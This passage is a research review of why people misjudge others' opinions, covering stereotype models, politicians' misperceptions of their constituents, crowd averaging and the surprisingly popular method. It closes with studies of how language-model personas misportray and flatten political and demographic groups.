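Forgetting could therefore make a whole population underestimate support for something, but probably not by enough to explain the largest gaps. If people's contacts are representative on average, the corrections for similarity cancel out and the average guess is $r$ times the true share. In the example, the average guess is 54% (0.9 × 60%), however similar friends are. In the climate survey of 125 countries, 69% of people would give up income and the average guess was 43%. For forgetting alone to explain that gap, $r$ would have to be about 0.62. The values that fitted the American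 and German data were between 0.77 and 0.90, and even 0.77 would give an average guess of 53%.

The model explains party politics less well. If friends tend to be alike, the Republicans a Democrat knows probably have views closer to Democrats' than most Republicans do. A Democrat who generalized from them would underestimate the gap between the parties, but studies usually find that people overestimate it. Democrats must therefore get most of their examples of Republicans from somewhere else, such as the news.

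### Exaggerating what makes a group distinctive

People may also judge a group by what sets it apart. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, base their model on the representativeness heuristic, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A type of person is representative of a group if it is more common there than in some comparison group. For example, people may think of Florida as full of retirees because it has more of them than other states, although most Floridians aren't retired. In the model, the share of a group that people believe belongs to a type is proportional to

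$$p \times \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{\theta}$$

where $p$ is the type's true share in the group, $q$ is its share in the comparison group, and $\theta$ is the strength of the distortion. If $\theta$ is 0, people believe the truth.

Suppose 20% of a party's members want to cut defence spending, 50% want to keep it as it is and 30% want to raise it. In the other party the split is 40/50/10. With $\theta = 1$, people's beliefs about the first party work out as follows:

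| View on defence spending | Share in the party ($p$) | Share in the other party ($q$) | $p/q$ | $p \times p/q$ | Believed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 7% |
| Keep it | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Raise it | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.90 | 60% |

The last column divides each weight by the total, 1.50. People believe that 60% of the party wants to raise spending, twice the true share, and they underestimate how many members want no change. They make the opposite error about the other party, believing that 60% of its members want cuts. If we score the three views 1, 2 and 3, the parties' averages are 0.4 points apart, but people believe the gap is 1.1 points.

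The exaggeration starts from a real difference, which Bordalo and colleagues call a "kernel of truth". This matches Graham and colleagues' finding that people know which moral values each side cares about more but exaggerate the difference. The model also implies that the error can be especially bad when groups are similar, because people then focus on the few members who make a group different. The parties in the example are similar in this way, since half of each wants no change.

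Beliefs about a group should also depend on which group people compare it with. If we compare the same party with one that splits 10/50/40, wanting to raise spending is no longer distinctive, and the believed share falls from 60% to 20% even though the party's actual views are the same. Bordalo and colleagues report that beliefs about both abstract groups in the laboratory and real political groups depended on the comparison and leaned towards representative types. Researchers have since used the formula to study how language models portray groups.

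Some of the exaggeration may come merely from sorting people into categories. Fernbach and Van Boven argue that sorting makes the categories look further apart and their members more alike. They cite research in which labelling people as "obese" or "normal" made their weights seem more different, and in which states looked more polarized on a map coloured red and blue than on one with shades of purple. Anger may add to this. In one experiment they describe, researchers made Democrats and Republicans angry, and these participants then saw the parties as further apart on how to respond to Hurricane Katrina and a mass shooting.

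People also read more into choices they wouldn't make themselves, so one disagreement can make someone seem like a different type of person. In the sandwich-board study, students who refused to wear the sign drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who wore it than about someone who refused, while students who wore it saw little difference. Fernbach and Van Boven say that people attribute an opponent's opinion to values or ignorance, and overlook how often opponents are just following their party on a policy they know little about.

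### Hearing more from some people than others

People who talk about politics a lot may differ from those who don't. Suppose 20% of a party's members are hardliners who each post ten times as often as the other members. Hardliners then write

$$\frac{0.2 \times 10}{0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 71\%$$

of the party's posts. Readers who treat the posts as a random sample of members will overestimate the hardliners' share by about 51 points. Reading more posts won't help. They would have to count people instead of posts, or allow for how often each person writes.

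News coverage could do the same thing, for example by quoting the politicians who say the most surprising things. This explanation doesn't require people to be biased against anyone. If it is right, people who read the same material will make similar errors regardless of party, and people who follow politics closely will make larger ones.

In the surveys by More in Common and by Ahler and Sood, people who followed political news more closely generally made larger errors, which fits that prediction. Unequal exposure would also help explain why Republicans and Democrats share many stereotypes about who belongs to each party.

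These results are correlations, however, and strong partisanship could lead people both to follow more news and to see the parties as further apart. The results also rely on people's reports of their own habits, so they don't show what people saw or who produced it.

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, but the ones that Zubrod and colleagues describe concern perceived agreement rather than perceived extremism. In a 2021 experiment, people who saw news feeds that matched their own views overestimated public support for those views, especially when the posts had many "likes". People strongly interested in the topic were more sceptical of such cues. Other studies from that year found that heavier users of social media showed more false consensus, though the link was weaker than laypeople expected. A feed full of allies can therefore make one's own views seem more popular, while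 a feed full of the angriest opponents can make the other side seem more extreme.

People who write about politics can also misjudge the public. Zubrod and colleagues cite a 2024 study of lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political insiders, whose perceptions of public opinion systematically reflected their own views. If such perceptions affect what they write, a few people's tendency to project their own views onto the public could reach a large audience.

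### How projection and pluralistic ignorance coexist

Projection makes people overestimate how many others agree with them, while pluralistic ignorance often makes them underestimate it. The two are compatible because false consensus only means that supporters of a view guess higher than opponents do, and both groups can still guess too low. Ross and colleagues illustrated this in 1977 with child abuse. Abusive and non-abusive parents might both underestimate how common it is, even if abusive parents give the higher figure.

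Dawes's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of people in a town support a new law, but supporters tend to keep quiet. Everyone has heard ten people give an opinion, four for the law and six against. A supporter adds their own view, which makes five supporters out of eleven, and estimates support at (5 + 1)/(11 + 2), or 46%. An opponent who does the same counts four out of eleven and estimates (4 + 1)/(11 + 2), or 38%. Supporters guess 8 points higher than opponents, but both think the law lacks majority support.

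When everyone sees the same misleading evidence, it lowers all their guesses about support, and people's own opinions then spread those guesses apart. This happened in the Riyadh sessions, where supporters guessed more accurately because they projected their own opinion onto others. If they had ignored their own opinion, they would presumably have guessed lower. The gap between supporters' and opponents' guesses is therefore a poor measure of how wrong a group is as a whole.

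### Which explanation fits which error

The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own.

| Error | Projection | Generalizing from contacts | Exaggerating distinctive types | Unequal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters think a view is more common than opponents do | Yes | Yes, if friends are similar | No | Yes, if each side mostly hears from itself |
| Both sides take a majority for a minority | No | Unlikely | No | Yes, if the majority is quieter |
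| People exaggerate the gap between parties | No | No | Yes | Yes, if extreme members speak more |
| People underestimate disagreement within a party | Possibly | Yes | Yes, but only with a larger gap between parties | Yes, if similar members do most of the talking |
| People think opponents accept wrongs that almost everyone condemns | No | No | Hardly | Yes, if the worst cases get the most attention |

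Exaggerating distinctive types is the most natural explanation for false polarization, but it fits the other errors about parties less well. Few people in either party approve of blatant wrongs, and if the shares are equal, $p/q$ is 1 and the formula predicts no error. In Puryear and colleagues' smaller survey, 9% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans accepted cheating on a spouse. With $\theta = 1$, the formula predicts that Democrats would put the Republican share at about 13%. That distortion is too small to explain why 38% of Democrats thought the average Republican would accept it.

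The formula also fits beliefs about disagreement within parties poorly. In the defence example, $\theta = 1$ lowers the believed standard deviation by only 12% in one party and 15% in the other. Halving it in the first party would take a $\theta$ of nearly 2.5, which would make the gap between the parties look about four times its real size. Dias and colleagues found that people understated the standard deviation by more than half while exaggerating the gap only moderately, or not at all. These figures are only a rough guide, because real opinions don't come in three types, but something else probably contributes to the error. One possible cause is that people's contacts are less varied than the population. In Galesic and colleagues' Dutch data, contacts varied much less than the population did, and people's estimates of the population also had too little variation.

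Unequal exposure can explain every error in the table, but it is hard to test unless researchers measure what people have seen and heard. Without that measurement, they can account for any error by assuming the exposure that would produce it. Projection is easier to test because researchers know people's own opinions and can supply the other evidence themselves.

Different kinds of reasoning can also produce the same average guess. If everyone follows Dawes's formula and knows only their own view, the average guess is one third plus a third of the true share. For a true share of 85%, that is about 62%, but the cautious rescaling of percentages that Landy and colleagues describe could produce the same figure. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by comparing supporters' guesses with opponents', since rescaling alone gives both groups the same guess.

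Bursztyn and Yang conclude that stereotyping, motivated reasoning (believing what one would like to be true) and pluralistic ignorance can each explain several of the patterns in their review, and that most existing studies can't distinguish between them. Studies that changed one piece of evidence at a time would be more decisive. Comparing a party with a different group should change people's beliefs about the party if they exaggerate distinctive types, but not if they only project their own views. Asking how many people oppose a policy, instead of how many support it, would show how much forgetting matters. In the climate survey, for example, 31% of people would refuse to contribute, but an $r$ of 0.77 would make their compatriots guess only 24%, so they would appear to overestimate support for climate action.

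## Whether experts, crowds and better questions do better

Most of the people in these studies had little reason to practise guessing what others think. Politicians have a strong reason, because they can lose their seats if they misread voters. They also meet more of the public than most people do, and some can pay for polls.

### Politicians and their staff

*Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) surveyed 1,803 candidates for US state legislatures in 2014, including 685 who already held office. The candidates estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policy statements. The researchers compared these estimates with a survey of 56,200 Americans from the same year.

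| Statement (shortened) | Support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require background checks for all gun sales | 84.3% | 48.5% | −35.8 |
| Ban assault rifles | 57.5% | 39.0% | −18.5 |
| Always allow abortion as a matter of choice | 55.3% | 46.0% | −9.3 |
| Give legal status to working, law-abiding illegal immigrants | 45.9% | 37.2% | −8.7 |
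| Allow same-sex marriage | 56.6% | 49.6% | −7.0 |
| Let police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38.2% | 50.1% | +12.0 |
| Let employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 43.6% | 47.1% | +3.6 |

The first five statements are liberal and the last two conservative, so the average politician overestimated how conservative the districts were on all seven, by 13.5 points on average. On four of the issues the average politician thought a majority was a minority, and on legal status the estimate was further from 50% than the true figure, so cautious guessing towards 50% can't explain the pattern.

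Republicans made larger errors than Democrats, but Democrats also overestimated their districts' conservatism on every issue except birth control. Democrats underestimated support for background checks by 32 points and Republicans by 42. The overall pattern hardly changed when Broockman and Skovron looked only at incumbents or only at competitive districts, or compared the estimates with the opinions of people who had voted. Politicians who had taken more polls weren't significantly more accurate, though most had taken none. The party difference also appeared where both candidates for the same district had replied. A flaw in the opinion survey can't explain that difference, because two different answers about one district can't both be right.

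The researchers suspect that politicians hear too much from some constituents. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House of Representatives. Gun owners were nearly twice as likely as the general public to contact elected officials, and those who belonged to the National Rifle Association were nearly four times as likely. This may be why the errors about guns were so large.

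Members of Congress rely on senior aides to sort through such messages. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed 101 of these aides in 2016. Over 80% said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to the advice they gave, but 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. In interviews, aides said their offices log calls, letters and emails and count how many are for or against a bill, which measures only the views of people who get in touch. Aides who had more contact with business and conservative groups were less accurate. In an experiment, aides were more likely to treat a letter as representative of constituents when it came from a business than when it came from ordinary constituents. Fewer than one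 in ten of the aides invited took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Politicians elsewhere do little better. In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues tested whether 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland could predict the results of an opinion poll. The Swiss politicians guessed only about their own party's voters, while those in the other three countries estimated public support for eight policy proposals. Their estimates of public support were off by 17.6 percentage points on average, compared with 20.9 for ordinary citizens. Politicians misjudged which side the majority was on for an average of 2.3 of the eight proposals, and citizens for 2.7. Of the politicians' mistakes about the majority, 70% were on proposals where at least 60% of the public agreed with each other. When politicians guessed about their own party's voters, their average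 error was about 20 points.

Walgrave and colleagues also compared politicians with random guesses, which would have missed by 28.6 to 32.0 points, depending on the country. But this is an easy standard to beat. If the true share is $p$ (written as a fraction), a number picked at random between 0 and 1 misses it on average by

$$0.25 + (p - 0.5)^2$$

The random errors imply that someone who answered 50% to every question would have missed by at most 19 points in Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium, and at most 26 in Germany. Politicians missed by 15.8 points in Wallonia and 20.3 in Germany. They clearly knew something, but they may have beaten a constant answer by only a few points.

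In the same interviews, politicians named the colleague they thought best at judging what the public wants, and 55% of them chose a current or former minister, party leader or parliamentary leader. Neither these leaders nor the colleagues named most often were more accurate about the general public.

The conservative error also appeared in all four countries, where 81% of politicians overestimated how conservative people were on average. The exception was immigration, on which Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was. Conservative citizens in these countries weren't consistently more likely to contact politicians, so differences in contact, which seem to explain the error in the United States, may not explain it elsewhere.

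Specialists can also be wrong about public opinion on their own subject. In 2024, 191 people attending the United Nations Environment Assembly guessed that 37% of people worldwide would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but the survey figure was 69%. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute says this error was comparable to the general population's. However, other research on elites, described in an interview published by the Niskanen Center, found a large false consensus effect but less sign of an overall conservative bias.

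All these studies compare guesses with opinion at one moment. Politicians might misjudge how many people support a policy but still notice when support rises, which matters if they mostly respond to changes in opinion. A project led by the University of Antwerp planned to test this in 15 countries in 2025.

### What averaging can and can't remove

The political scientist Robert Weissberg argued in 1978 that a legislature could represent the public well even if its members misread their own voters, because their errors would cancel out. The errors cancel out less if members tend to misread their voters in the same direction.

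Suppose each person's guess is the truth plus a shared error $b$, which is the same for everyone, plus an individual error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of $s$. If $n$ people guess independently, averaging leaves $b$ untouched but divides the variance of the individual errors by $n$. The expected squared error of the average guess is therefore

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

If guessers share an error of 15 points and their individual errors scatter by 20, one guesser has an expected squared error of 225 + 400 = 625, a typical miss of 25 points. Averaging 100 guessers reduces the expected squared error to 225 + 4 = 229, a typical miss of about 15 points. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first few people, and no crowd can get below 15 points because averaging doesn't remove the shared error.

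Real guessers aren't independent, because they watch the same news and talk to each other. If the individual errors of any two people have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected squared error becomes

$$b^2 + s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{n}\right)$$

The table uses the same values of $b$ and $s$.

| Number of guessers | Typical miss, independent | Typical miss, correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
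| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 19.6 |
| 20 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| 100 | 15.1 | 18.1 |
| 10,000 | 15.0 | 18.0 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.25, averaging even an infinite crowd reduces the scatter only as much as averaging four independent people would. The correlated part acts like extra shared error that varies from question to question. For example, a week of unusual news might push everyone's guesses up on one issue and down on another.

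In the 125-country climate survey, the average of nearly 130,000 people's guesses was still 26 points too low. Broockman and Skovron likewise argue that legislators' errors don't cancel out, because the same kinds of people make themselves heard across districts.

A more varied crowd can help if its members err in opposite directions. Democratic politicians underestimated support for the religious exemption on birth control by 2.5 points and Republicans overestimated it by 12.9, so an average that gave each party equal weight would be 5.2 points too high. On background checks, the same average would be about 37 points too low, because both parties guessed far too low. Among the congressional aides, every Democrat underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform, and nearly every Republican overestimated it, so a mixed group would have done much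 better than either party alone.

We could also measure the shared error and subtract it. Shifting all seven of the politicians' average estimates 13.5 points in the liberal direction reduces their mean absolute error from 13.5 to 7.8 points. But we need surveys to measure the error, and once we have a survey on an issue we no longer need the guesses. The method is useful only if the same correction works on issues that nobody has polled. The Canadian and German errors about immigration were in the opposite direction, so a correction based on other issues would have made them larger.

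### Better questions for the same people

Better questions can reduce the shared error. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, asked 788 Canadian municipal politicians to place their average constituent on a left-right scale, and also to spread 20 tokens along the scale to represent all their constituents. The politicians' single-number answers were 0.67 points too far to the right, while the average of their tokens was only 0.19 points too far. For comparison, men and women differed by 0.5 points in the researchers' surveys of citizens.

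Some of the politicians placed the tokens before giving the single number. Their single numbers were also more accurate, showing about two-thirds of the full improvement, so much of the benefit seems to come from thinking about constituents for longer. The order of the tokens supports this, because politicians' first tokens were close to their own position but their last few had little or no connection with it. Right-leaning politicians still placed their constituents too far to the right. The experiment was about general ideology, so we don't know whether tokens would correct errors as large as the one about background checks.

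Researchers can also ask people about their friends, relatives and colleagues, whom they usually know better than the wider population. In *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (2018), Galesic and other colleagues asked voters what percentage of their contacts would vote for each candidate. In the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections, the answers predicted the result better than participants' own voting intentions. They also helped predict results in individual states and last-minute changes in how participants meant to vote.

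One reason this can work is that people who answer a poll also report on people who don't. Suppose two candidates, A and B, each have half the vote, but A's supporters are more willing to answer polls and make up 60% of the participants. Asking people how they will vote puts A on 60%, which is 10 points too high. Now suppose that 60% of the contacts of A's supporters will vote for A, compared with 40% of the contacts of B's supporters. Asking about contacts gives

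$$0.6 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 40\% = 52\%$$

The error falls from 10 points to 2. In this example, the remaining error is the original error multiplied by the difference between the two sides' social circles (10 × 0.2). If each side knew only its own supporters, the difference would be 1 and the question wouldn't reduce the error.

Asking people about their contacts also requires that they know what those contacts think. The men in Riyadh underestimated support for women working even though they knew roughly half of the others in the room. The method should work best for things that people talk about or can see, such as votes, jobs and health, and may help little with opinions that people keep to themselves.

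### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes a minority knows something that the majority doesn't, and an average or a majority vote loses that knowledge. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), by Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, describes a way to recover it using people's beliefs about what others believe. Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

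The method has three steps, shown here with invented figures:

1. Each person answers the question. 65% say yes and 35% say no.
2. Each person predicts how many others will say yes. Those who said yes predict 83% on average, since they see no reason for anyone to disagree. Those who said no predict 74%, because they know about Harrisburg but expect most people to make the obvious mistake. The average of all the predictions is 80%.
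3. The researcher compares the votes with the predictions. "Yes" got 65% when people expected 80%, and "no" got 35% when they expected 20%. "No" is the surprisingly popular answer, so the method chooses it.

To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would say yes if it weren't. Suppose also that people know these two percentages but aren't sure which case is true. Each person's prediction is then a weighted average of 65% and 90%, so it must fall between them. The actual vote is therefore lower than the average prediction if Philadelphia isn't the capital, and higher if it is. Comparing the two gives the right answer in both cases, even though the majority says yes in both.

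The figures of 83% and 74% follow from the same assumptions if everyone starts out thinking there is a two-in-three chance that Philadelphia is the capital. Those who lean towards yes after consulting their memory then put the chance at 73%, so they predict 65 + 0.73 × 25 ≈ 83. Those who lean towards no put it at 36%, so they predict 65 + 0.36 × 25 ≈ 74.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, on dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions, and on the prices of artworks. The method made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

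The method fails if the people who know the answer don't realize that others don't. If those who said no had assumed that Harrisburg was common knowledge and predicted that only 25% of people would say yes, the average prediction for "yes" would have been 63%. Since 65% actually said yes, "yes" would have been surprisingly popular, and the method would have chosen the wrong answer. Social projection can cause this problem, since it leads people to assume that others know what they know.

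### Why this doesn't settle questions of value

Suppose 30% of a town wants to ban dogs from its parks, but people predict that only 20% do. The ban is surprisingly popular, but choosing it would overrule 70% of the town. In the Pennsylvania example, the minority deserves extra weight because it has information the majority lacks. But the people who want a ban may simply dislike dogs and know nothing their neighbours don't.

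The result would also depend on how people misjudge each other. If uncertainty pulled the average prediction up to 40%, opposition to the ban would be surprisingly popular instead, even though nobody's opinion had changed. For a question of value, the comparison measures a perception gap, not which side is right. The method might still help with factual parts of the dispute, such as whether a ban would reduce dog bites.

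If the aim is only to find out what the town thinks, the vote already gives the answer, as long as people vote honestly. Prelec had proposed a way to encourage honesty in 2004, in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. People give their own opinion and predict everyone else's, and the researcher pays them according to a score. For a person who chooses answer $k$, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{x_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j x_j \log\frac{y_j}{x_j}$$

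where $x_j$ is the share of people who choose answer $j$, $y_j$ is this person's prediction of that share, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer $k$. The first term pays people more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. The second term rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum of zero when a prediction is exactly right.

Honest answers have a higher expected score because, as Dawes argued, a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. By his formula, someone who supports a policy and knows only their own view estimates support at 67%. They know that opponents who reason the same way will estimate it at 33%, so they should expect the average prediction to be about 56% (two-thirds of 67% plus one-third of 33%). To them, support is therefore likely to be more common than people predict, and they can expect a higher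 score if they admit to it. With natural logarithms, the expected first term is about +0.14 if they say they support the policy and −0.63 if they claim to oppose it. By the same reasoning, an opponent can expect a higher score by admitting opposition.

This payment can encourage people to report their own views honestly when nobody can check them, which a prize for the closest guess doesn't do. But the argument depends on a large group whose other members also answer honestly and who share the same starting beliefs. The payment must also matter more to people than any reason they have to lie. Someone who fears losing their job over an opinion probably won't reveal it for a small bonus.

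Few participants could work out the incentive on their own, so researchers usually tell them that honest answers score better. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec did this in a 2012 survey of over 2,000 US psychologists about questionable research practices, with donations to charity as the reward. Of those given the incentive, 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had found the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of those without it. The survey was anonymous, so the psychologists risked little by confessing.

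## How language models portray a group when they answer as its members

A researcher can tell a language model that it is a Republican and give it a questionnaire, instead of asking Democrats what Republicans think. The idea became popular after Argyle and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model prompted with demographic details could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). Marketers and product designers now use such simulated respondents. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues reported that the models got the overall level of support for a policy about right, but not the links between who people are and what they think, according to *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026).

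A simulated group can be wrong in the same two ways as a person's guess about a group. Its average view can differ from the real group's, or its members' views can be too similar.

### How human errors could reach a model

Outsiders write much of the text about a group. People seldom mention their own religion when they write about mortgages or football, so a post rarely contains evidence that its author is an Evangelical. The word "Evangelical" mostly appears in text about Evangelicals, which outsiders may have written. A model told to answer as an Evangelical could therefore repeat outsiders' beliefs about what Evangelicals think.

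Text by the group's own members can mislead too, because the most vocal members write more than their share and others hide their private views. A model could learn such text perfectly and still misjudge the group.

Preference training could then narrow the answers. Suppose 60% of a group would answer yes to a question and 40% no, and each rater in the group rewards the answer they would give. A model that answers yes 60% of the time earns the reward 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always answers yes earns it 60% of the time, so training favours the majority answer and the minority answer disappears.

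Researchers have tested whether models sound like outsiders, and they have some indirect evidence about the effects of preference training. The main persona studies don't test whether vocal members or views that members keep private distort a model's answers. Testing this would require training text whose authors can be identified, and ideally a confidential survey of the same people. Comparing personas with a survey measures the personas' errors but doesn't identify the text that caused them. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, acknowledge that they can't tell whether the errors they found come from the training data or something else.

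### Answers that sound like an outsider's

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities in the United States, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B to speak from the perspective of each identity. They collected 100 answers per identity and question, and used six measures to judge whether these were closer to the members' own answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

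One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today. Four models were each scored on six measures, giving 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to members' own in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. The pattern disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase a text more positively, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

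When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, for example, it mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. It built an opinion about immigration policy around the only detail it was given about the person.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name such as Darnell Pierre. The answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants, though names helped less for White personas. This supports the outsider explanation, because people's writing appears beside their names more often than beside their group labels. The researchers suggest that the models portrayed White people as outsiders would because White people rarely mention their own race. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't examine the training text, and all four models date from 2023 or earlier.

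### Too little variety within a group

All four models also gave less varied answers than the human members of each group, on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five answer categories. The method could explain some of this, since people categorized their own answers and GPT-3.5 categorized the models'. But the models' answers also varied less on measures of wording and meaning, which treated people and models alike. For instance, when the models answered as non-binary people, they often described how hard it was to have their pronouns ignored, while one real participant explained that he used both "he" and "they".

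Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.

Wang and colleagues blame the basic training objective, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This part of their argument is weak. The usual objective, cross-entropy, is

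$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

where $p_k$ is the true share of answer $k$, $q_k$ is the model's predicted share, and a lower score is better. For a group that splits 60/40, a model that predicts 60/40 scores 0.67. One that predicts 90/10 scores 0.98. The objective therefore penalizes a model for underestimating a minority, and in principle the best model reproduces the group's full variety. Narrow answers are more likely to come from later training, from how people sample the answers, or from the model's failure to work out who is speaking.

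Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, offer evidence that later training matters. They measured models' perplexity on Reddit posts written by people. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between 8 equally likely options. Models trained to follow instructions typically had perplexities 50% to 100% higher than their base models, so they were worse at predicting ordinary human writing. The trained models may have become too narrow, but a shift to a different style would produce the same result.

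Removing the moralizing isn't enough to restore the variety. The developers of Wizard Vicuna Uncensored left out training examples in which a model lectured the user or refused to answer, but its personas were still less varied than people. It was still a chat model, so other parts of its later training may have reduced the variety.

### Too much distance between groups

People exaggerate real differences between groups, and models often do so more. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested this on ten questions from the American National Election Study. They asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on each scale, which is not quite the same as playing a party member. They then compared the answers with where Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves, using a formula from Bordalo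 and colleagues' work on stereotypes:

$$\text{predicted Republican position} = R + \gamma\,(R - D)$$

Here $R$ and $D$ are the parties' true averages and $\gamma$ is the exaggeration. If $\gamma$ is 0, the prediction is right. If the prediction for Democrats is off by the same $\gamma$ in the opposite direction, the predicted gap is $1 + 2\gamma$ times the real one. The last column of the table gives the result.

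| Who placed the parties | $\gamma$ | Predicted gap if the real gap is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.66 | 4.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 4.3 |

The human figure agrees with Westfall and colleagues' estimate from the same series of surveys and has the same weakness, since respondents may have been thinking of politicians. But the models answered the same question as the people, so wording alone doesn't explain why the models exaggerated more. The averages are imprecise, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.2. A $\gamma$ of 1.66 can't hold where the parties are far apart, since it would place them beyond the end of a seven-point scale.

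On a moral questionnaire that 919 people filled in, the exaggeration was smaller, with $\gamma$ between 0.02 and 0.90 for five of the models and −0.33 for Llama 3 8B. Most models overstated how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority but were nearly right about harm. The liberals in Graham and colleagues' study made their biggest mistake about harm, so the models didn't simply copy the human error.

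Jeoung and colleagues also tried warning the models about stereotyping, asking them to give reasons, and asking them to revise their answers. They measured how strongly a model associated one party with its most distinctive answer, relative to how many of the party's members gave that answer. For GPT-4, the score on the election questions fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, compared with 18 in the survey data. For Llama 3 8B, the warning raised the score from 11 to 17. A lower score means fewer extreme associations, but it doesn't show that the model placed the parties' positions accurately.

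### When group membership explains too much

A larger gap between groups and less variety within them have a combined effect that is easy to underestimate. Researchers often measure how much of the variation in answers a characteristic such as party explains. For two groups of equal size, the share is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{g^2/4}{g^2/4 + s^2}$$

where $g$ is the distance between the groups' averages and $s$ is the standard deviation within each group. If $g$ is 2 and $s$ is 3, party explains 10% of the variation. Doubling the gap raises this to 31%, and so does halving the spread. Doing both raises it to 64%. Two moderate errors can turn party from a weak clue into one that almost decides the answer.

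Chen and colleagues found that language models can exaggerate how closely people's political views are tied to their other attitudes. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B the demographic details of real survey respondents and had the models answer ten questions from the US General Social Survey as those people. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among the real respondents, but up to 67% among the models' personas. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% among the real respondents and 60% to 69% among the personas.

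Those are the most striking cases. When the models gave a single answer to each question, the median overstatement on the US survey was 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model. This format makes some overstatement almost inevitable, because a model that always gives the most likely answer for a description removes the differences between people who share it. But the models also exaggerated when the researchers asked for the probability of every answer, so the format isn't the only cause.

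The study also used 16 questions from the World Values Survey in 63 countries, which makes it one of the few tests outside US party politics. This part covered 32 combinations of a question and a characteristic, such as country. Personas from the two Claude models and the larger Llama significantly overstated the importance of the characteristic in 30 or 31 of the combinations, and those from the smaller Llama did so in 22.

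Chen and colleagues estimate that the models' personas made differences between groups two to four times too large. In at least half of the US cases, a team that relied on the personas to decide which group to approach would also have chosen the wrong one.

The personas also did not predict individuals' answers well. On the US questions, a table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics was right 58.9% of the time, while the models were right 49.6% to 58.9% of the time. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the models' single answers were right 17.0% to 24.9% of the time. The table had the advantage of real survey data, but anyone with access to such data could use it the same way.

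### Accurate totals can hide inaccurate groups

Shor and colleagues show that a model's estimates of public opinion can look reasonable for the whole population even when they are wrong for every group within it. In their unfinished working paper, about 30 models each answered 30 policy questions as respondents to a 2021 US survey. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average error in estimated support was 10 percentage points for the whole sample, but 18 points for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans. The group errors average about 21 points when weighted by group size, so roughly half of the error cancelled out when the groups were combined. We would expect this if the model portrayed Democrats as too liberal and Republicans as too conservative.

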